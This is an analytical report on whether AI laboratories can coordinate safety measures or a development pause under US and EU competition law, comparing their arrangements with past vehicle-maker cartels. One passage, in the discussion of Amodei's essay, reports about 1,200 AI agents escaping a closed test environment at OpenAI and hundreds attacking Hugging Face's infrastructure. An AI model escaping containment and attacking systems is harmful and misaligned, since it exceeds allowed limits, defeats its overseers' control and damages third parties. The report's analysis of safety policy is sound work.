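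The work on copying deserves closer attention than ordinary threat reports because the companies have more money at stake. A copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but it can also undercut the original on price. If the companies went on to agree on which customers to refuse or what to charge for access, they would be coordinating sales. Bloomberg did not report any such agreement, but it relied on unnamed sources. Outsiders otherwise depend largely on what the Forum and its members choose to publish.

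### The July letter and the call to slow down

In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number soon passed 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of "automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they did not call for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague.

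The letter resembles the carmakers' joint lobbying on emission laws, which the European Commission's competition department accepted. It doesn't commit the signatories to anything and leaves the decision to governments. But each company learned from it that many people at its rivals would also like the option of going slower. That matters because, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), each laboratory thinks it would lose too much by slowing down alone.

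Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One of his reasons was an accident at OpenAI in July. About 1,200 AI agents escaped from a closed test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and negotiations with authoritarian governments.

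Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators from an organisation such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff. They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but could not suppress a finding because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would also admit evaluators with employee-level access.

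These pledges work against the kind of secrecy the recycling cartel depended on, in which carmakers hid how recyclable their cars were so that nobody could demand more. An evaluator who can publish makes it harder for a laboratory to hide either a weak safeguard or an unusually good one, and an evaluator who works at several laboratories can compare their safeguards.

That second advantage also carries a risk, because such an evaluator would know every laboratory's plans. If it told one company that its safeguards were already the strongest, that company would learn that it could do less without falling behind. Evaluators could avoid this by releasing comparisons to everyone at once, or by giving them only to a public authority.

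The evaluators' independence is another concern. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* alleges that METR receives part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also reports that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A laboratory that chooses and pays its evaluator has some influence over how strict the evaluator is, though a financial tie does not prove bias.

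The second step in Amodei's plan is much closer in form to the vehicle cartels. Companies would coordinate common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei called this "legally challenging" and said that the US government would need to exempt the talks from antitrust (competition) law. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the plan within hours. But Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan. None of these statements contains an agreed limit.

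### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

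These are minimum requirements, which a company may exceed. They govern how a company supervises itself but do not set a level of safety for its models. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply while one tests far more thoroughly than the other. Amodei, who signed the accord, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

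The part of the accord that most resembles the earlier cases is a commitment near the end that the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", as quoted in CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*. The recycling cartel grew out of this kind of working group. A meeting might recommend two weeks of outside testing before a release, which would be useful if each company could still test for longer. But if the participants assured each other that nobody would test for longer, they would be agreeing to limit testing. The published recommendation could be the same in both cases, so only someone who had attended the meeting or read its minutes would know which agreement they had made.

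A government representative could attend the meetings, keep the minutes and publish the reasons for each standard, but the quoted text does not require any of this, even with the president's signature.

The accord also does not cover the whole industry. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, while two of the signatories, xAI and Nvidia, do not. Companies that adopted any joint standard would therefore face competition from companies outside it, which would make the standard harder to use as a cartel but also less effective as a safety measure.

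### Promises that depend on rivals

Some laboratories have made promises that take effect only if a rival acts in a certain way. In its Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to being the first to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do). *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the clause as a precedent for cooperation. Keeping the promise would remove a competitor just as another company was about to gain a very powerful product, so the public would depend heavily on OpenAI's judgement of who counts as safety-conscious.

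An article in Lawfare describes another laboratory's statement that it would halt its most lucrative development if its competitors verifiably did the same. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches describes a June 2026 pledge by Anthropic in similar terms, and dismisses it as "a pledge that never has to be kept" because one rival will always refuse. That may be right, but the offer still has some value, because it lets a laboratory say publicly that it would slow down if others did, without having to slow down alone.

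A condition can also work in the other direction. A laboratory's policy could, for example, allow it to weaken its safeguards whenever a rival released a comparable model without them. The laboratory might defend this as realistic, since its own caution prevents little harm if users can get the same help elsewhere. But a rival would also learn from the policy that it could cut its own safeguards without facing a safer competitor for long. Even if the two laboratories never spoke, the policy would reveal how little safety the first would offer in response, much as the carmakers' signal did.

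Anthropic's latest measures do not depend on rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wanted to slow it down. He announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* attributes the difference between the two waiting periods to pressure on laboratories from investors.

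One company's decision to wait 14 days is not an agreement, and rivals may copy it without colluding. They would be colluding if they assured each other that none would wait longer. A published figure gives them an obvious level to agree on, as the legal limits did for the vehicle makers.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides when its own safeguards are good enough to proceed. However, Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk. METR has begun assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices, so it may be able to check such claims in future.

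| Arrangement | Minimum or upper limit | Could it reveal how little safety rivals will offer? | Dates or prices | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's information sharing | Neither | Yes, if companies discuss their own plans | None reported | Little beyond what members publish |
| July letter | Neither | No | None | The whole request is public |
| Embedded evaluators | Minimum level of access | Yes, if evaluators pass on rivals' plans | None | Evaluators may publish |
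| Coordinated limits on pace (proposed) | Upper limit on capability | Yes, depending on what the talks cover | Possibly dates | Not settled |
| White House accord | Minimum controls, with no safety level | Yes, at the regular meetings | None | An outside auditor for each company |
| Offers to halt if rivals do | Upper limit on capability, if triggered | Not by themselves | Possibly dates | Rivals' halts must be verifiable |
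| Anthropic's measures of November 2026 | One company's own limits | Only what Anthropic announces | Its own dates | METR, in part |

### Two invented agreements

Suppose four laboratories have each developed a better filter to stop their models from helping anyone make a dangerous virus. The filters slow down answers and sometimes block legitimate biologists. A law will require such filters in 18 months, and the laboratories agree not to release theirs before then.

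This repeats the Euro III agreement. The companies have set an upper limit on safety, told each other what to expect and chosen a date. An outsider would notice nothing here either. If the companies also agreed on an extra charge for the filter, the common date would protect that charge, as a common date did for trucks.

To see how much harm the agreement might do, suppose each of the four laboratories receives 1,000 dangerous requests a month. The existing filter misses 200 of them and the new one misses 50. Without the agreement, one laboratory would have released its new filter immediately, and the other three would have followed six months later to avoid looking careless. The first would have stopped 150 more requests a month for 18 months, or 2,700. The others would each have stopped 150 more a month for 12 months, or 5,400 in total. Under the agreement, the laboratories therefore let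 through about 8,100 requests that they would have stopped if they had competed. The total would be a little lower in practice, since some people the first laboratory turned away would have tried another.

Most of that loss comes from the three companies that would have followed. Safety competition, meaning rivalry in making a product less harmful than the law requires, is valuable because one company's improvement leads others to follow. Amodei describes something similar as a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. An agreement not to move first would remove this pressure on competitors.

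The laboratories might say that an early release would let attackers study the filter before the law made it universal. Any of them could reach that conclusion independently and wait to release it. They could also take the evidence to a government agency and ask it to set the date.

Suppose the same four laboratories agree on a test instead. An independent body sends each new model a set of dangerous requests, and no laboratory releases a model that refuses fewer than 90% of them. Each laboratory may aim higher, and the body publishes every score. This agreement works like the minimum standards in the requirement sheets. A laboratory that reaches 98% can advertise its score, and customers and regulators can ask why the others did not reach it.

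The details could still undermine the agreement. If the laboratories agreed to publish only whether a model passed, a score of 98% would look the same as 90%, repeating the agreement not to advertise recyclability. They could also choose an easy test in the hope of avoiding a stricter law. And if the test cost millions of dollars, it might keep smaller companies out of the market without making anyone safer. Publishing the full results avoids the first problem. The other two are easier to avoid if someone other than the four laboratories sets the pass mark and the fee.

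### The harder case of a pause

A coordinated pause, in which developers agree to stop or slow specified work under the same conditions, resembles a cartel on most of the four questions. The companies accept an upper limit, may fix dates, and each learn what their rivals will not do. Holland & Knight warns that others can characterise such agreements as restrictions on output or innovation. Lawfare's article argues that a coordinated pause may be both the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

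A pause differs from the vehicle cartels mainly in that it limits capabilities that may cause harm, whereas the truck and car makers limited equipment that reduced it. The nearest equivalent in the car industry would be an agreement not to sell a powerful new diesel engine until someone had developed a catalyst to clean its exhaust.

Companies can profit from a pause whether or not it benefits the public, so their enthusiasm for one is no evidence that it does. Suppose the two carmakers in the earlier example, which clean beyond the legal limit only to keep up with each other, were instead two laboratories racing to train more capable models. If the payoffs stay the same, each laboratory earns 100 when both hold back and 95 when both race, so they gain by agreeing, as the carmakers did. Only the effect on other people differs, since the carmakers' agreement left them breathing dirtier air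 and the laboratories' agreement might protect them from a dangerous model.

As in that example, either side can earn more by secretly breaking the agreement, so a pause needs verification. A laboratory that suspects its rival of continuing has good reason to continue too.

A pause also has drawbacks for the public, even if everyone keeps to it. Prices for existing models may stay the same for longer when no better ones appear, and the leading companies save money on training while keeping their lead. People also go without improvements in medicine or software, including some that would have made AI safer, since more capable models can help find security flaws. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts work on security, safety and alignment (making models behave as intended), but Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies. In a pause covering several companies, each would be tempted to describe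 more of its research as safety work.

The terms of a pause can limit these drawbacks. Companies could restrict it to one kind of work, such as using a new model to design its successor, and remain free to set prices, win customers and improve safeguards. They could also publish the conditions for ending it and set an expiry date, so that it would not continue merely because it suited them. An outside body should hold the detailed schedules, since laboratories don't need to know one another's dates to follow the rule. Under a 60-day wait, for example, rivals who knew that a laboratory had finished a model on 1 March would also know that it could not use the model to improve the next one before 30 April.

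If a legislature set the waiting period, the companies would not need to agree on one. Amodei now puts most of his effort into legislation. Under his proposal, authorities could block the training or release of a model that lacked adequate safeguards, and could extend the waiting period. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas.

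### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

Unlike the vehicle makers, AI companies face few binding legal limits. The law often requires nothing specific of them, so it is harder for them to agree tacitly to do only what it requires. The public also lacks a clear standard for judging whether a laboratory has done enough. New laws would supply that standard, but companies might then find it easier to agree to do no more than the law requires.

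The harm is also much harder to measure for AI. Engineers can measure NOx on the road, yet the upper estimate of the harm from the AdBlue agreement is still more than three times the lower one. The greatest concern about AI is a disaster that has not happened, and nobody has an accepted way to calculate how much a given safeguard lowers its probability. A company could exploit that uncertainty to defend itself against an accusation of weakening safety, or to exaggerate the benefits of a pause.

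An AI safeguard is often easier to change than an AdBlue tank, because a laboratory can update a filter at any time on a model that it runs on its own computers. Collusion on such a filter could therefore end quickly once one laboratory broke the agreement. But a company that has released a model for others to download cannot make them install the update.

Laboratories may also favour restraint because they fear the technology itself, a reason the carmakers lacked. Few people at BMW or Daimler probably feared that NOx would destroy their company. According to Basu, Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a disaster would harm its owners and staff too. A laboratory could want its rivals to slow down because it fears what they might build or because it is ahead of them, and its public statements would be the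 same in either case.

### Cover for a cartel, or fear of cartel law

Critics suspect a commercial motive. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse", though it also proposes a way to structure safety talks. The American Conservative argues that Amodei's plan would create a cartel and burden new companies with rules that only large ones can afford. The vehicle makers' history gives this suspicion some weight, since their engineers had good technical reasons to meet and still ended up restricting competition. But neither that history nor the critics' arguments show that any AI laboratory has agreed to offer less safety.

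Others worry that the law will prevent useful cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* reports concern within the laboratories that working together will attract antitrust scrutiny, and notes that Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what is allowed. This evidence comes partly from companies that would benefit from looser rules, so it deserves somewhat less weight. Still, the AdBlue case gives lawyers reason to be careful about any meeting where rivals compare safeguards.

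The work against model copying suggests that this fear does not prevent all cooperation. According to The Slop's *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft*, a news summary that relies on unnamed people, the companies limited their cooperation because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed them to share. They still worked together on the problem, which threatened their revenue. A company has less reason to accept the same legal risk for a safety measure that mainly benefits other people, so legal uncertainty may discourage this kind of cooperation the most, even though the public needs it most.

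## Whether competition law lets AI laboratories agree to slow down

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, also called xAI). According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make their subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent subscribers across the United States. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they accept that any company may slow down by itself and object only to an agreement to do so.

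US and EU law both make this distinction, but they differ on what companies may say in defence of an agreement.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US law against cartels, bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts use two main tests to decide which agreements it covers. They treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal *per se*, which means the companies get no chance to justify them. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against any benefits to competition.

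The *per se* category resembles the EU's restriction by object but is harsher, because in Europe companies can at least ask for an exemption under Article 101(3).

A coordinated pause may fall into this category because it looks like a limit on output: it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The Supreme Court said in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn such limits without further inquiry because they so often harm competition. But the case concerned college football, and the Court inquired further because a sports league cannot exist unless the teams agree on some rules. Laboratories could argue that judges have too little experience of safety pauses to condemn them automatically.

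Besides the federal authorities, state attorneys general and private claimants can sue a laboratory, and private claimants can recover three times their loss. A laboratory's lawyers therefore have to consider years of litigation even if they expect to win.

The subscribers' first difficulty is proving that there was an agreement. US courts do not treat rivals as conspirators merely because they watch and follow one another. Amodei published an essay, and three other leaders responded favourably the same day, but none of them named a limit that all would observe. The subscribers also cite the July letter, in which employees of several laboratories described the pressure not to slow down alone. That letter asked the government to act, and the subscribers say they do not object to companies asking for regulation. In November, the Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*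 (2026) still described the case as a new lawsuit.

### Professional Engineers and the safety defence

Laboratories that escaped the *per se* rule would still have to justify a pause, and the obvious justification is safety. The Supreme Court rejected a defence of this kind in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

An engineering society had forbidden its members to compete for work on price. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless engineering and endanger the public. The Court declined to consider whether this was true. It held that Congress, in passing the Sherman Act, had already decided that competition produces better goods and services, and that judges could not decide otherwise for one industry. It called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It added that so many products,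 including cars, can cause serious harm that an exception for dangerous ones would amount to repealing the law.

Some antitrust specialists think the ruling also limits the authorities. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the business lobby's poll of experts, quotes one who argues that the ruling may prevent agencies from accepting less competition in return for more safety. The same expert worries that if safety can justify an agreement, companies will soon use other social goals as excuses.

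The engineers' society banned price competition on every project, simple or dangerous, whereas laboratories could agree to pause only when a model fails a test. Felstead adds that AI risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction, so a court might be more lenient. This second difference is smaller than it looks, since a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

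The ruling leaves companies free to argue that an agreement makes competition work better. If customers cannot tell which model is safe, a common test with published scores lets them compare models, and laboratories can then compete for customers who care about safety. That defence suits a shared minimum test much better than a pause. Laboratories might say that a pause gives them time to make a more reliable product, but a judge would ask why each could not take that time by itself. They would have to answer that a laboratory pausing alone would lose customers to faster rivals, which comes very close to the argument the Court refused to hear, that competition is too dangerous.

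### Four versions of a pause

The legal risk also depends on how the laboratories arrange the pause. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called "coordinated pausing". Evaluators test each advanced model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and holds back related research. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too. Work resumes only when safeguards meet agreed thresholds.

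Alaga and Schuett described four ways to set this up. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assessed each under the Sherman Act.

In the voluntary version, each laboratory decides for itself whether to stop, under public pressure alone. This carries little legal risk because there is no agreement, but it may not achieve much. Anthropic has said that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change which company is in front.

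A formal pausing agreement carries the most risk. The laboratories would sign a contract promising to commission outside tests, tell each other about failures and stop work when its terms require it. A court could easily read the contract as a written promise to supply less.

In the third version, each laboratory signs a separate contract with the same auditor, so none promises anything directly to a rival. But each promises the auditor that it will stop some of its own work when another company's model fails. If laboratory A's model fails a test on weapons, laboratory B must stop work on a similar model, even though B's model has failed nothing, and B's customers have to wait. Felstead thinks this cross-commitment may function like a coordinated restraint. He also thinks that an independent auditor, applying objective tests with no discretion, would give the laboratories a respectable argument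 that the rule of reason applies. If the auditor counted as a standard-setting body, a US statute might guarantee that treatment, though he leaves this question open.

The laboratories could lower the risk further by dropping the cross-commitment, so that each stops only when its own model fails. But B could then continue with an untested model, which is one of the things the scheme is meant to prevent.

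In the fourth version, the law requires the pause. Companies that stop because a statute tells them to have not conspired with anyone.

Whatever makes a pause reliable also helps to prove that an agreement exists, so the laboratories cannot solve the problem by drafting more carefully. Each participant needs a commitment from the others, prompt notice of failures, a way to check that rivals have stopped and some penalty for those that have not. All of these would be evidence in a lawsuit. The truck makers' fax about Euro IV, in which the sender asked anyone who could not commit to the date to reply, served a similar purpose in their cartel and later helped to convict them. A vaguer pause would be harder to attack in court, but it would give each laboratory less reason to believe that the others had stopped.

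### The European starting point

Keeping an agreement vague would help the laboratories even less in Europe, where a concerted practice is enough for an infringement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the Commission's acting competition chief made this point about pricing algorithms in March 2026.

Article 101(1)(b) also lists agreements that limit technical development, which describes a pause almost exactly. A good motive may not prevent such an agreement from being treated as a restriction of competition by object. In 2008 the Court of Justice held that Irish beef processors had restricted competition by object when they arranged to cut their industry's capacity, even though they saw this as a way to rescue it from a crisis.

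The Commission has since become somewhat more receptive to public-interest agreements. Its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, which cover cooperation between competitors, include a chapter on sustainability. If companies show that an agreement's main purpose is sustainability, and this casts reasonable doubt on whether the agreement is harmful by its nature, the Commission will examine its actual effects instead. The guidelines define sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure. They do not mention AI safety, so a laboratory could not be sure that they cover it, but they are the nearest model.

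The chapter contains a "soft safe harbour" for sustainability standards. A standard that meets six conditions is unlikely to restrict competition appreciably. The harbour is soft because a standard that fails a condition is not presumed illegal but needs a closer look. The table applies the conditions to two possible agreements, one on a shared safety test and one requiring laboratories to wait at least 60 days before using a new model to build the next.

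| Condition | Shared test with published scores | Minimum 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Any interested competitor can join an open process | Can be met | Can be met |
| Outsiders have no duty to comply | Can be met | Can be met, but outsiders may overtake |
| Participants may go further | Yes, by scoring higher | Yes, by waiting longer |
| No unnecessary exchange of sensitive information | Yes, if the tester keeps plans confidential | Only if an outside body holds the dates |
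| Outsiders have fair access to the standard | Yes, if the test is affordable | Yes |
| No significant rise in price or fall in quality, or a combined market share of at most 20% | Probably | Doubtful |

The 60-day wait limits how fast capabilities can grow, but it does better than one might expect because, as a safety rule, it sets only a minimum, and any laboratory may wait longer. The AdBlue agreement would have failed on that point, because the carmakers signalled that none of them would clean exhaust gas more than the law required.

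The last condition is the main obstacle to the two-month wait. The leading laboratories together almost certainly hold more than 20% of any market for advanced models, so they would have to show that the wait does not significantly reduce quality. Customers may well see getting each improvement two months late as a loss of quality. The laboratories would then have to defend the agreement under Article 101(3).

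### The four conditions for an exemption

Article 101(3) first requires that the agreement improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Ordinary research partnerships meet this requirement easily. A 2023 EU regulation, which Felstead quotes, states that joint research can be expected to bring progress when companies contribute complementary skills. A pause stops some research, so the laboratories would have to present safer technology as the improvement and support that claim with evidence. Since the chance of averting a disaster is hard to estimate, they would do better to cite something specific, such as a vulnerability that evaluators had found and engineers could repair in six weeks.

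They must also show that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit. The Commission's guidelines accept that an agreement can harm people as customers but benefit them as members of the public. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel, for example, also breathe cleaner air. But the customers in the affected market must themselves gain enough to make up for what they lose, and benefits to other people do not count towards this.

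An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 50 million Europeans subscribe to AI services, and a two-month pause denies each of them an improvement worth €5 a month. Together they lose €500 million. Suppose the pause also lowers the chance of a disaster that would cost Europe €50 billion, spread evenly over 450 million people. If everyone's benefit counts, the pause makes up for the subscribers' loss once it lowers that chance by one percentage point. If only the subscribers' benefit counts, it has to lower the chance by nine percentage points, because they are one in nine of the population.

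This rule would also have given an odd result in the AdBlue case. Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that car buyers gained from the agreement, but that the damage to health was about four times as large as their gain. A test based only on the effects on customers would have favoured the carmakers on this condition, although their agreement would have struggled to meet the others. The same test would count against a pause in AI development that left subscribers slightly worse off but protected everybody.

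Regulators can choose to count benefits to people other than a product's buyers. In its 2023 guidance on green agreements, the UK's CMA said it would count the benefits of climate change agreements to all UK consumers, because it considered climate change a special kind of threat. Supporters of an AI pause could make the same argument about a disaster that would affect whole populations, but the CMA limited its exception to climate change, and they would have to persuade the competition authority to accept the comparison.

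Laboratories could partly meet the third condition, that the restriction be indispensable. The Commission accepts that a company may hold back from a costly improvement because rivals that do not follow would take its customers, and the laboratories describe their own position the same way. Anthropic's decisions to delay training its next model and to wait 14 days weaken the argument somewhat, because they show that a laboratory can slow down a little by itself, though not that it could wait 60 or 90 days without losing too many customers to rivals. The laboratories would also have to justify each term separately. A pause on using models to design their successors might be necessary, but an exchange of release dates would not be if an outside body could hold the dates.

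Felstead notes that the EU's AI Act already requires the makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Companies do not also need an agreement on a danger the Act deals with adequately, but they can cite any gap it leaves as a reason for one.

Finally, the agreement must preserve competition in a substantial part of the market. Laboratories that paused one kind of training could still compete on price, customer service, new uses for existing models and safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, an agreement can cover a whole industry as long as the companies still compete hard on at least one important aspect. A short pause with an expiry date could therefore satisfy this condition. An open-ended halt to all new models would be much less likely to, because the companies compete in large part by offering better models.

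European law allows a safety defence that the Supreme Court has ruled out in the United States, but it requires evidence that the laboratories may not have. The laboratories would also have to judge for themselves whether their agreement meets the four conditions, and bear the risk of being wrong. The Commission can issue an informal guidance letter on a new question, but the letter does not bind a court.

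### What American officials have offered

In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published general guidelines for US companies on working with competitors. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024. They considered the guidelines outdated, according to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

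In the first half of 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into what should replace them. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists submissions that asked for guidance on AI security. They came from groups with different political outlooks, including RAND, a large policy research institute; the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation; the Council on Strategic Risks; and the Law Reform Institute.

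Officials have been encouraging but have made no commitments. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but also wanted to make sure that companies followed the rules on sharing information. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that he was open to "nuanced new approaches" and declined to discuss the laboratories' joint work against model copying.

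By September, Stanley Woodward was running the division. He said the government was considering whether to update a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, in which the two agencies assured companies that they could generally share technical information about cyber threats. He also offered to meet any laboratory with a concern and said that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. That seems to have changed, since Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

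An updated statement would help laboratories share threat reports much more than it would help them agree to a pause. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal note, says that the 2014 statement covered technical information such as the signatures of an attack, not output or strategic plans. Release dates, training investment and the pace of development are closer to what competition law forbids.

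A laboratory with a definite plan can instead ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains how the department would regard the plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Several of the experts in the Chamber of Commerce poll preferred this route, and one asked for "prompt (!)" replies. According to *Just Security*, both procedures often take months. That is too long for a laboratory that has just found a dangerous flaw, though negotiators planning a pause for next year could wait.

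A more serious weakness is that guidance and letters describe what federal officials intend to do but do not bind state attorneys general or private claimants. Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver", but only Congress, not an agency, can give immunity from lawsuits like the one the subscribers filed.

### The bill to exempt safety agreements

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced such an exemption on 23 July 2026, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. Members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House of Representatives the same day. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information and help on the AI risks it lists. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks.

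The list covers theft or misuse by hostile countries, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer adequately control. It also includes AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers, and systems that are open to unauthorised access.

Companies planning a delay would have to give the Justice Department advance written notice stating the risk and the scope of the restriction. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct serving another aim. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. Even companies that had acted in good faith could lose their protection from such an order if the delay was likely to increase AI risks overall.

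These rules separate the two kinds of agreement in this report fairly well. Laboratories that jointly postponed a better safety filter, as the truck makers postponed Euro III, would raise the risk and could not rely on the exemption. Laboratories that attached a common surcharge to a pause would have trouble showing that safety was their only purpose. The bill is meant to protect agreements such as a pause after a model has shown that it can escape human control.

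The bill still has gaps. Its express statement that it does not permit price-fixing or market-sharing covers only exchanges of information, so the "exclusive purpose" test is the only safeguard for delays. That test may also be too strict for honest companies, because a pause nearly always saves the participants money, and a claimant could call that saving a second purpose. The bill requires notice but not approval, and it sets no maximum length for a delay.

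The Justice Department would also have to keep the notices secret. Companies have some reason to want this, since a notice might describe a dangerous flaw. But customers and outside researchers could not check whether the stated risk justified the delay, or even learn from the government that the laboratories had agreed to it. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring a public summary that left out the technical details.

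A narrower alternative is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss. The Act currently excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests covering such agreements if they are linked to a specific safety problem, under a transparent process with a time limit. This would protect companies less than the Senate bill, because judges would still weigh the agreement under the rule of reason and could apply *Professional Engineers*.

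Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, and the House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment of 18 June with a similar legal defence. In mid-November, however, the Chamber of Commerce's experts were still discussing an exemption as a hypothetical, and hardly any wanted one. An American law would not protect the laboratories in Europe, where Article 101 would still apply to an agreement that affected European customers.

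### Whether an exemption would protect incumbents

Ferguson said in September that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time set off "all of my alarm bells". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he thought the regulations would shield established companies from challengers. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few companies with shared commercial interests writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

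An exemption from competition law is a poor way to protect the leading AI laboratories unless regulation also holds back their smaller competitors, for example by requiring a licence or a test that small companies cannot afford. If only the leaders pause, the others get time to catch up, and Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could let less cautious developers close the gap. An exemption without regulation is also a poor way to make AI safer, because the least careful developers could ignore the pause.

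The bill's supporters reply that it would help small companies too. The Frontier Model Forum has no start-ups among its members, and small companies have less money for the legal advice they need to cooperate safely. An article in *Just Security* by people who helped to develop the bill makes this case and argues that the bill's safeguards, taken together, make abuse highly unlikely. The writers have a stake in the bill, and their claim about abuse is too strong. AdBlue engineers would also have said, mostly truthfully, that they met for technical reasons, and years later a court would have found it hard to separate the good reasons from the bad.

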